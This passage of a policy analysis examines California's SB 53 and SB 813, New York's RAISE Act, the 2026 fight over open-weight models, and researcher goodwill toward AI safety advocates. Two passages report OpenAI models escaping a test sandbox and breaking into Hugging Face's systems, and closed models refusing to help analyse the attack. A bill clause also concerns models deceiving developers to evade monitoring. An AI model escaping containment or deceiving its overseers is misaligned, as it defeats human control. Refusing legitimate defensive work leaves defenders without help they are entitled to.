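| Who has duties | Developers of models over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Companies that have trained a model over 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $100 million in annual revenue |
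| Safety protocol | Publish one and take reasonable care | Publish one and carry it out |
| Releasing a model despite a serious risk | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the company must publish its reasons |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down copies the developer controls | Disclose whether the company can do so |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
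| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster | Plan for a public computing cluster |

The most important change is in the third row. Under SB 1047, a company that found an unreasonable risk of catastrophe would have had to withhold the model. Under the July version of SB 53, it could release the model anyway, as long as it explained how it had made the decision and the limits of its tests. The state would try to discourage reckless releases through publicity and the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

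SB 53 covered somewhat different disasters from SB 1047, which had included cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage. The new bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, if they involved a dangerous capability such as giving expert help with weapons or evading human control. Companies would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around monitoring, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

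The legislature later removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. He had asked in his veto message for rules that followed the evidence, and SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned. But the law still used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Two of his main complaints about SB 1047 therefore also applied to SB 53, which suggests that he had cared more about how heavy the duties were than about the threshold.

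### Who still objected

Some of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047 also opposed SB 53, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which had signed the 2024 veto letter with NetChoice. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had also asked for a veto in 2024, softened a little. In July 2025 it led a coalition that was "opposed unless amended", meaning that the coalition might drop its opposition if the bill was changed.

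OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also lobbied over SB 53. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted California to exempt companies that followed looser federal or international guidelines, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, thought the company's talk of harmonising the rules was disingenuous because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

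The bill's supporters included three sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. StateScoop reported that a coalition of consumer and technology groups also urged Newsom to sign it. The groups compared AI with social media, which they thought regulators had neglected until it was too late.

The Assembly committee's summary of SB 53's main opponents lists no open-source organisation. This is weak evidence that open-source developers liked the bill, but it left out most of what they had complained about in SB 1047. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had told Roll Call (2024) that SB 1047's wording would probably shut out people building on open source, from Meta to universities and nonprofits. Under SB 53, companies would have to publish their test results and describe any testing by outsiders,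 whether they published a model's weights or sold access to a closed model.

Several smaller provisions also suited open releases. Companies had to explain how they secured "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model did not break the security rules. They had to monitor incidents only in models they controlled. The bill dropped SB 1047's separate rules for fine-tuned copies.

The July text also barred the attorney general from extending the law to smaller developers himself. If he found that less wealthy developers, or those well behind the frontier, could create a substantial risk of catastrophe, he would have to report this to the legislature. This addressed the common fear that a rule for a few rich companies would gradually spread to universities and start-ups, but it would also slow the state's response if a small developer built something dangerous.

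SB 53 also gave universities and national laboratories four of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute. But as in SB 1047, the CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the legislature funded them, so SB 53 guaranteed researchers no computing time.

### Did opponents of SB 1047 support SB 813?

While Wiener was working on SB 53, another Democratic state senator, Jerry McNerney, proposed a voluntary scheme. The version of SB 813 that the legislature considered in 2025 would have worked like this:

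1. The attorney general designates private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and checks their expertise and their independence from the AI industry.
2. These bodies set safety standards and certify developers that meet them.
3. If a certified model or application injures someone or damages property, its developer is immune from certain lawsuits.

SB 1047 would have given the state a new way to sue developers, while SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for outside scrutiny. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that lighter proposals like SB 813 were winning over opponents of SB 1047. Its evidence was a letter of 17 April 2025, published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 813.

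At least five of the letter's 21 signatories had already favored SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had written to Newsom in support of it, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had called the veto "incredibly disappointing" (Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*). The best-known academic opponents, Li, Ng, LeCun, Howard, Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia, did not sign. Politico may have been right about some of the less prominent signatories, but the letter does not show that the leaders of the campaign against SB 1047 had changed their minds.

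It is better evidence that supporters of SB 1047 were flexible. They had called that bill the bare minimum in August 2024, and eight months later they backed a scheme that no company had to join. They may have thought a weak law was better than none, or that the certifying bodies would develop useful standards. The signatories explained only that they disagreed among themselves about policy and that the technology was changing too fast for ordinary agencies.

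SB 813 also drew opposition from both businesses and lawyers who sue companies on behalf of injured people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California as opponents. The committee also said that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Critics of SB 1047 had accused Hendrycks of a similar conflict of interest.

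The chamber's opposition to SB 813 is hard to explain by its earlier complaints about kill switches and liability in SB 1047, because SB 813 was voluntary and would have protected companies from lawsuits. The software trade group BSA gave one reason in August 2026, after McNerney had substantially rewritten the bill. It feared that courts would give weight to the new standards, so a company that declined a voluntary audit might look negligent. That is a reasonable legal worry, but it would apply to almost any official safety standard.

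Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026 over the objections of industry groups that, like Li, had opposed SB 1047. Sen. McNerney's office said the law carried out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, Li's working group, which had endorsed independent evaluation of AI.

### New York's RAISE Act and the old objections

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and required them to publish a safety protocol and put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. The attorney general could have sought penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

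Peter Salib, a law professor, found the arguments against RAISE familiar. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who had objected that RAISE's terms were ambiguous, that the attorney general lacked resources, that the fines were too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that there might not be enough auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made much the same objections to SB 1047, adding that it might burden smaller open-source developers more than big closed laboratories.

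Salib conceded that each of the critics' objections had some merit, but thought they would apply to almost any law, because all laws contain some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any fixed cost hurts small companies more. He was sceptical of most AI regulation himself, but thought RAISE and SB 1047 were unusually careful bills, and that people who agreed AI might cause mass deaths should accept them. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein preferred a single federal law and supported a ban on state AI laws. Salib saw no sign that Congress would pass a safety law to replace the state ones.

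This is a strong reply to complaints about vagueness and enforcement, but a weaker one on open source. RAISE's requirement of "appropriate" safeguards raised a problem Howard had pointed out earlier, that developers no longer control some copies of their models. That is not an objection to AI safety laws in general, since SB 53 is one that largely avoids the problem.

Ng continued to oppose AI safety laws. After the veto, he warned in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the struggle to protect open source was "not yet over". In his newsletter in July 2025, he regretted that Congress had dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws and criticised RAISE as a threat to open source that would not make people meaningfully safer. As in 2023, his reason was that he thought lobbyists could easily persuade lawmakers to pass rules that hurt competition when a technology was new and poorly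 understood.

After the old objections were raised again, New York also ended up with a milder law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a tenth of the lower figure Salib gave for the earlier bill.

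### The dispute over open weights in 2026

By 2026 open models faced a different threat. Chinese companies published most of the strongest ones, and some American officials wanted to restrict them. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to a trade blacklist, PPC Land reports, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but the idea of restrictions came up again in July 2026 as the Chinese model Kimi K3 gained attention.

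In June the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, and the technology writer Kevin Xu feared that open models would be next. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), they argued that open source lets students learn, inventors build without paying large companies, and newcomers challenge monopolies. They also argued that a ban would hurt American start-ups, which already relied on Chinese open models, and push the rest of the world toward China's technology.

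Lambert and Xu's economic argument is stronger than their safety argument. They accepted that officials should monitor open models that might reach the frontier, but added that openness generally makes models safer because engineers can "tune out unwanted model behaviors" such as censorship. The same techniques can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon. They wrote for a general audience and did not discuss what should happen if monitoring found a dangerous model.

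Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

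The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. The letter did not mention China, though the proposed restrictions targeted Chinese models.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 original signatories. At least seven of them had opposed or criticised SB 1047, directly or through their staff or the AI Alliance: Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs. By 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 signatories, with additions including EleutherAI and Stoica and Zaharia's company, Databricks. No university was on the list.

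A company could sign this letter without opposing a law like SB 53. The signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open models, and a duty to publish a safety plan is not that kind of restriction. They also called for rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Newsom had given similar reasons for his veto, but the working group he then appointed had concluded that governments should sometimes act before harm occurs.

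### When OpenAI signed

Accounts of when OpenAI signed the letter differ because Nvidia and Microsoft kept adding names without changing its date. PPC Land lists OpenAI among 77 organisations whose names appeared on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined over the weekend, and Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed "days after" publication.

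OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted on Friday 24 July. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) included it among 32 signatories at 17:03 on 25 July. If that is Beijing time, it was just after 2 a.m. on Saturday in California, so OpenAI joined within about a day, on Friday or early Saturday. Google had joined by Saturday evening in California, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026).

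Masnick thought the two companies reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. That is plausible for both, but OpenAI had little to reconsider. 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that before OpenAI signed, Altman had already welcomed the letter and said he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary AI. OpenAI had asked the Senate for licences in 2023, then opposed SB 1047, and was now warning against premature restrictions, which continued a two-year shift in its position.

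### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He did not see how banning American businesses from using Chinese models would stop terrorists or foreign armies.

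Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that broad access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

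His word "necessarily" overstated the letter's claims. The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, and did not claim that it always favours defenders. But they stated without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability", and they did not discuss biology, where the case for openness is weakest.

An incident that month supported both sides. Axios reported that during a test, OpenAI models had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of their security rules, so the company used open models that it could run itself. The attack is a reason to worry about what capable models can do, but Hugging Face's response also shows why defenders want models that nobody else can restrict.

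Amodei wanted three policies instead of a ban: stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. He was encouraged by industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

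Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good. This is exaggerated but partly true, since chip controls and limits on distillation would slow down the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models. Amodei also did not say what should happen to an open model that fails a test, though the obvious answer is that its developer would not be allowed to publish the weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release, modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. This resembles the deployment licences of 2023. So Anthropic could oppose a general ban on open models and still support rules that would stop particular ones.

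David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if rivals could not give theirs away. But Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights, sells more chips when more companies run models. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter appeared, more than 1,100 AI company employees, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. A company's signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence of what its researchers think of safety rules.

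### Gonzalez on safety and power

Joseph Gonzalez, the second name on the 2024 veto letter, published a very different argument in June 2026, a month before the companies' letter. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, which he wrote with Parth Asawa, describes two camps. One fears that bad actors will misuse powerful models and wants to restrict access to them. The other suspects that the talk of danger is a way for a few laboratories to gain power, and wants open models as a counterweight. Asawa and Gonzalez called both concerns "absolutely legitimate".

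They wrote that new models had become demonstrably better at finding flaws in software, and that each generation seemed to offer more help with biological weapons. Nobody knew how to enforce safeguards on an open model after its release. They concluded that campaigning for open weights without dealing with safety was not a real solution, and that open science did not always require publishing the weights.

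Asawa and Gonzalez were just as worried about leaving the subject to the laboratories. Policymakers had to rely on companies for information about the models they were supposed to regulate, and even outside evaluators depended on those companies for access. Asawa and Gonzalez thought it naive to take the laboratories' policy advice at face value, though they did not accuse them of bad faith. Gonzalez had defended open-source models in his 2024 message to Newsom, but two years later he did not present open release as a sufficient answer.

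As a remedy, Asawa and Gonzalez proposed a new kind of public-interest institution, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists. It would do frontier research, train scientists and advise lawmakers, and trusted researchers might study the internals of private models under secure conditions. They compared this with medicine, where the company that develops a drug does not alone decide whether it is safe. University researchers would gain funding and influence, so the proposal also serves their own interests, but it would address a problem that both camps recognise.

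The essay does not mention SB 1047, and Gonzalez did not say that he had changed his mind. He may not have thought he had, since the veto letter had supported regulation that was "grounded in evidence" and made AI safer. The evidence had changed. On cybersecurity, Asawa and Gonzalez cited Anthropic's work in 2026 on finding software flaws. On biology, they cited a 2025 report by Anthropic, but also OpenAI's trial of January 2024, which had found no significant benefit from GPT-4 and was already available when Gonzalez opposed the bill.

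They thanked Matei Zaharia, the third signatory of the veto letter, for comments on a draft, though this does not show that he agreed with them. His company signed the industry's letter the following month.

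## Did the campaigns cost safety advocates goodwill among researchers?

The campaigns probably cost safety advocates goodwill among people who build and use open models, though nobody has measured how much. A few people have said that disagreements over open source worsened their opinion of safety advocates. There is less evidence about professors. Some of those who fought SB 1047 kept working with colleagues who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the surveys that might have detected a change of opinion were run at the wrong time or asked about something else.

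### What lost goodwill would look like

Goodwill here means researchers' willingness to listen to safety advocates, work with them, sign statements with them or accept their funding. The campaigns reduced goodwill if they made a friendly or neutral researcher less willing to do these things. To identify a loss, one has to know what the researcher thought of advocates before and after the campaigns, and why her opinion changed.

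Much of the hostility of 2024 was older than the campaigns. LeCun thought fears of extinction were exaggerated long before anyone drafted SB 1047. The professors who dismissed Hobbhahn did so in 2022, when hardly anyone was proposing licences, and Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that year that most top AI researchers had no sympathy for safety. The campaigns could not have cost advocates support they never had, but they could still have turned indifferent researchers into active opponents who would take steps such as writing to the governor.

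Researchers can disagree with safety advocates about the risk and still have goodwill toward them. A researcher may doubt that a language model will ever help a terrorist, but still be happy to review a paper on interpretability or use the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster.

People can also oppose a bill without turning against its sponsors or against safety work. Oleksii Kuchaiev, who signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, listed his job as director of AI model alignment at Nvidia. In industry, alignment often means training a model to follow instructions, which is very different from preventing extinction, but he clearly did not object to making AI behave as intended. Gonzalez signed the same letter and wrote two years later that the fear of misuse was legitimate.

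Jeremy Howard's case is harder to judge. In 2023 he was friendly enough to comment on a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and some safety advocates thought the paper then alienated him. But Howard already believed strongly in giving everyone access to AI. A year later he was still willing to argue about policy and was explaining technical definitions to the staff of a California committee, though that doesn't show whether he would have worked with the same people again.

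### People who say they changed their minds

The clearest first-hand account of lost goodwill comes from a commenter on an online forum popular with safety researchers, who had thought well of AI safety when it meant alignment and interpretability, which seemed like good and neglected causes. Later, the movement seemed to the commenter fearful, opposed to progress, and hostile to open source and competition. The commenter worried that if it succeeded, open models would be banned and OpenAI's competitors shut out.

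Unlike most complaints about safety advocates, that account includes both an earlier good opinion and a reason for losing it. The commenter was also agreeing with somebody else, so was not alone in feeling this way. But the commenter imagines OpenAI stopping at GPT-4, which suggests that the comment dates from 2023, before SB 1047. If so, it is evidence only about the earlier talk of pauses and licences. It is also unclear whether the commenter did research.

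The commenter also seems to have treated OpenAI, developers who used restrictive licences and advocates of regulation as one movement. The main example of hostility to open source was OpenAI, which kept its models closed and sold access to them. That was the company's decision, and no safety group had the power to make it. Another example was a family of licences that let people download a model but forbid certain uses. Companies and researchers who wanted to publish their models had adopted those licences, so it makes little sense to blame the licences on people who wanted to stop publication.

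A second account comes from a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who wrote in 2025 that safety advocates had failed to appreciate open-source developers' worries about concentrated power and had turned those developers against them. This admission is useful because an effective altruist has little reason to invent such a failure. But it describes how other people felt, and the commenter was at least as upset about the way OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. Another participant replied that the real dispute with reasonable open-source developers was over how much AI would help ordinary people make biological weapons and whether defenders could keep up. If that is right, some of the apparent hostility was disagreement about the risk, and politer campaigning would not have removed it.

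Forum comments are a poor sample of researchers' views. Angry people post more than contented ones, which exaggerates the loss of goodwill. But researchers who have given up on safety advocates altogether have probably stopped reading the advocates' forums, so the comments leave them out.

Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations at the centre of open-source AI, responded more mildly than the commenters. They may have thought worse of the bill's sponsors in private, but in public they kept discussing the bill and tried to improve its text.

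Individual messages in the *Open Letter* vary much more. Travis Porco asked Newsom to "ignore these doomsayers who have no evidence". Nikolas Ciminelli, an investor at Samsung Next, told him to listen to researchers and not to "dogmatic thought leaders that make their livings by inspiring fear". Both attacked the advocates themselves, but neither said he had previously viewed them favorably.

Others objected only to the bill's timing or design. Eric Auld of Together AI wrote that he was "not dogmatic on these issues" but found the bill premature because nobody yet knew the right safety standards. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that companies would copy one another's precautions to avoid lawsuits, which would discourage better ones. Aaron Gokaslan, a doctoral student at Cornell, said he had helped create OpenWebText, a public dataset for training language models, and was "happy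 to chat". He was addressing the governor, not CAIS, but he was the sort of young researcher advocates had hoped to win over, and he sounded more like someone who felt he hadn't been consulted than like an opponent.

Some researchers moved the other way. Hinton and Bengio began to worry publicly about catastrophe in 2023 as language models improved. In 2026 Asawa and Gonzalez cited new evidence about software flaws and biological weapons. In each case, AI progress seems to have mattered more than anything advocates did, which is a reason for caution in crediting or blaming their campaigns for changes of opinion.

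Meta is probably not another example of a shift in opinion, although it looks like one. The Center for AI Safety pointed out at the time that none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement. In July 2026 its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and 61 other people who gave Meta as their employer signed the employees' letter asking for help to pace frontier AI. But Meta had hired new people, including Zhao, who came from OpenAI in 2025, so the signatures are little evidence of whether its earlier staff had changed their minds.

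### What the surveys asked, and when

Surveys should settle this question better than anecdotes, but the largest one came too early. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, a few months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. All of them had recently published at one of six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had found email addresses for 20,066 such authors, and about 14% took part.

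These researchers answered the survey after the pause letter, the extinction statement and Altman's request for licences. They still broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks of AI deserved higher priority. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the campaigns of 2023 had turned researchers in general against the subject, that should have shown up in their answers.

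But researchers can want more safety research without liking safety advocates. Gonzalez objected to SB 1047 partly because he thought safety research needed open models, so he could consistently have told Grace's team that such research deserved more money. More than half of the respondents also thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. Someone who mainly worries about a government using AI to control its population may want more research on risks and still fear a licensing agency.

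The series began in 2016, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the original questions, so the series is suitable for measuring change. However, all three rounds happened before SB 1047. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed nearly the same population in May 2024, the month the California Senate passed the bill, but it asked whether AI could have experiences of its own. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar AI experts were with AI safety ideas and had them read a short text about a possible threat. This could help distinguish people who reject the arguments from people who have never encountered them. But Field collected no personal information, so nobody can survey the same experts again to see whether their views have changed.

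The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel that comes closest to the design needed. The institute surveyed its experts in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, and they expected AI to have a greater impact the second time. But both rounds came after the veto, and the questions were about AI's effects on society rather than safety advocates.

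| Survey | Dates | Sample | Why it cannot measure a loss from SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, second round | June to August 2022 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, about a quarter as many as in 2023 | Before the bill |
| Grace and colleagues, third round | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors, about 14% of those with known addresses | Before the bill |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 8 to 30 May 2024 | 582 researchers, 6.2% of those who received the invitation | Asked about experience in machines |
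| Field | Published in 2025 | AI experts | Asked once, about familiarity and risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mid-2025 and April to May 2026 | A standing panel of experts and forecasters | Both rounds after the veto |

None of these surveys asked researchers the same question about openness, regulation or safety research before and after SB 1047. Comparing different questions from different years is unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift the answers enough to look like a large change in opinion. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that machines would outperform people at every task by a given year, and asked others in which year the chance would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

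Researchers' opinions can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to advocacy. The same survey's overall forecast for that milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Any change in researchers' attitudes toward safety advocates by 2025 could therefore partly reflect two more years of progress in AI.

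The low response rates could also hide a loss of goodwill, because people who dislike safety advocates may ignore their surveys. Suppose half of all researchers are friendly to the advocates, and 18% of the friendly ones answer a survey but only 10% of the rest do. The response rate is then 14%, and 64% of respondents are friendly. Now suppose a bitter political fight reduces the friendly share of researchers to 40%, and the others become so fed up that only 5% of them answer. The friendly share of respondents would rise to 71%, even though the share among all researchers had fallen by ten points.

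These numbers are invented, and researchers who get an email about the future of AI may not know or care who sent it. But the example illustrates how even a survey of thousands can mislead. Random error in a survey of that size is only two or three percentage points, and a change in who replies could shift the result by far more.

The response rates are not a good measure of goodwill, although they fell from about 14% in the autumn of 2023 to 6.2% the following May. Different teams ran the two surveys, and the second invitation email mentioned only that the survey had to do with AI, so researchers could not have been put off by its specific subject.

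### Who signed what

Signatures are public and dated, and each is a small act of cooperation. If the campaigns drove away researchers whom advocates had already won over, some who signed the extinction statement in 2023 might have signed statements opposing regulation in 2024.

The professors who led the opposition do not appear to have been former supporters of the safety campaigns. Ten university teachers, among them Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia, Ganguli and LeCun, signed the 2024 letter asking for a veto. None of the ten is among the first few hundred signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Berkeley's computer scientists were divided from the start. Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt signed the statement, and three of their colleagues headed the veto letter a year later. The professors who opposed the bill may well have been neutral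 in 2023, since many people who don't object to a statement never sign it.

A signatory who had come to think less of CAIS could also have kept quiet, and no list would show that. The comparison rules out only a visible withdrawal of support by professors.

In November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock market flotation, CAIS organised another statement, against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The statement's page listed 92 names on the day it appeared, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 within a week.

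| Statements compared | Names in common |
|---|---|
| Extinction statement (2023) and letter for SB 1047 (2024) | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
| Extinction statement and veto letter (2024) | None of the veto letter's ten university teachers |
| Extinction statement and statement on Anthropic (2026) | At least 23 of the 92, including David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Lionel Levine and Will Fithian |
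| Letter for SB 1047 and statement on Anthropic | Lessig |
| Veto letter and statement on Anthropic | Guillaume Verdon, Joseph Jacks |

At least a quarter of the first signatories on the 2026 list had therefore signed with CAIS before. This shows that CAIS kept some of its earlier supporters, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning as a field. Only about ten of the 92 are academics who specialise in AI, and at least five of those had signed in 2023. Most of the other professors are mathematicians, philosophers or lawyers. But the AI specialists who are not among the early signatories of 2023 include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, the field's main American society.

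Guillaume Verdon runs the hardware company Extropic and, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible. In September 2024 he told Newsom that small start-ups "would be paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity" of SB 1047, which the CAIS Action Fund had co-sponsored. Yet two years later he signed a statement that CAIS had organised, alongside Hendrycks and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI. Hendrycks said that the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

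Verdon was ready to sign a statement with safety advocates, which by the definition above is a form of goodwill, but he need not have changed any of his opinions to do so. Someone who thought SB 1047 was regulatory capture could readily endorse the statement's complaint that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". CAIS could endorse the same words for the opposite reason, since Constantin reports that it accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

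Some signatories may not have felt they were doing the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) a favour. CAIS says in its newsletter that it led the effort, but its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says CAIS "joined" a coalition, and the statement's own page mentions CAIS only as Hendrycks's employer and in the contact addresses. Someone who disliked CAIS could have signed without noticing its role.

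Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, is a more interesting case than Verdon because nobody from his company signed the 2023 extinction statement. His signature is at least evidence that the fight over SB 1047 had not made cooperation impossible. But Anthropic had refused that July to join Hugging Face and the other companies in defending open weights, so Wolf had his own reasons to criticise it.

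The same caution applies to missing names. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the extinction statement and the letter supporting SB 1047, so their absence from the 92 hardly suggests that they had turned against AI safety. Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, signed the extinction statement with Hendrycks in 2023, but by 2026 he was organising against their company. Safety advocates had fallen out, and a researcher who stayed away may have wanted to avoid the dispute.

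Some people signed documents that supposedly belonged to opposite camps. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and Mozilla's statement on openness in October. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for publishing image models, also signed the extinction statement. They could worry about the long-term danger and favour open models at the same time, and a survey that sorted researchers into two sides would have misclassified them.

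### Working together after the fight

Stoica and Li were willing to work with signatories of the extinction statement, which takes more effort than signing a document. Stoica wrote a policy proposal with Dawn Song in 2024, and Li later led Newsom's working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

However, Song and Cuéllar are not lobbyists for CAIS. Stoica could respect a colleague's concern about extinction and still refuse to answer an email from Hendrycks. Academics may have kept their professional ties with each other while losing trust in the advocacy groups, and that loss would hurt advocates without showing up in joint papers.

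Attendance at safety events and requests for CAIS's free computing would measure goodwill more directly. CAIS published such figures for 2023, but even a complete series could mislead. The field has grown, so a social in 2026 could attract more people than one in 2023 even if a larger share of researchers disliked the hosts. Researchers who cannot afford chips may also ask to use CAIS's despite detesting its politics.

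### FTX, OpenAI's board and the industry

Researchers had other reasons to think less of safety advocates. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the main policy campaigns began. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism. Effective altruists also funded much of the work on AI safety, so a researcher who knew very little about either could easily have formed a bad impression of both.

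A year later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without a detailed explanation, and he returned within days. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, so many people saw the episode as an attempt by safety advocates to seize control of a company. The commenter who regretted the polarisation over open source called the board's action a wake-up call about AI safety's reputation. The dismissal came after the licensing proposals and less than three months before SB 1047, so its effect on researchers' goodwill is very hard to separate from theirs.

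The effect of industry campaigning is even harder to separate from that of the safety advocates' campaigns, because both concerned the same bill. A student who believed Y Combinator's warning about jail, or Li's about kill switches, might have blamed CAIS for a threat that the bill did not pose to her. CAIS would still have lost her goodwill, even though her grievance was mistaken. Both the bill and the industry campaign would have contributed to that loss, since Andreessen Horowitz and the others could not have campaigned against the bill if nobody had proposed it.

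Events in 2026 made it even harder to tell how SB 1047 had affected researchers' opinions of safety advocates in 2024. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the kind of incident that safety advocates had long warned about. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that within days dozens of companies led by Nvidia had announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, and that many of them had also signed the letter against banning open weights. A researcher at Hugging Face could have come away more afraid of advanced AI, more attached to open models, or both, and either change could have altered her opinion of safety advocates.

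Comparing researchers who depended on downloaded models with those who didn't could have separated some of these causes. The scandals over FTX and the OpenAI board gave both groups about the same reason to distrust safety advocates, but the proposals to restrict open weights threatened the first group much more. If goodwill fell mainly in that group, the policy campaigns would be a likelier cause than the scandals. Somebody would have had to survey the same researchers in early 2023 and again in 2025, and ask which models they used.

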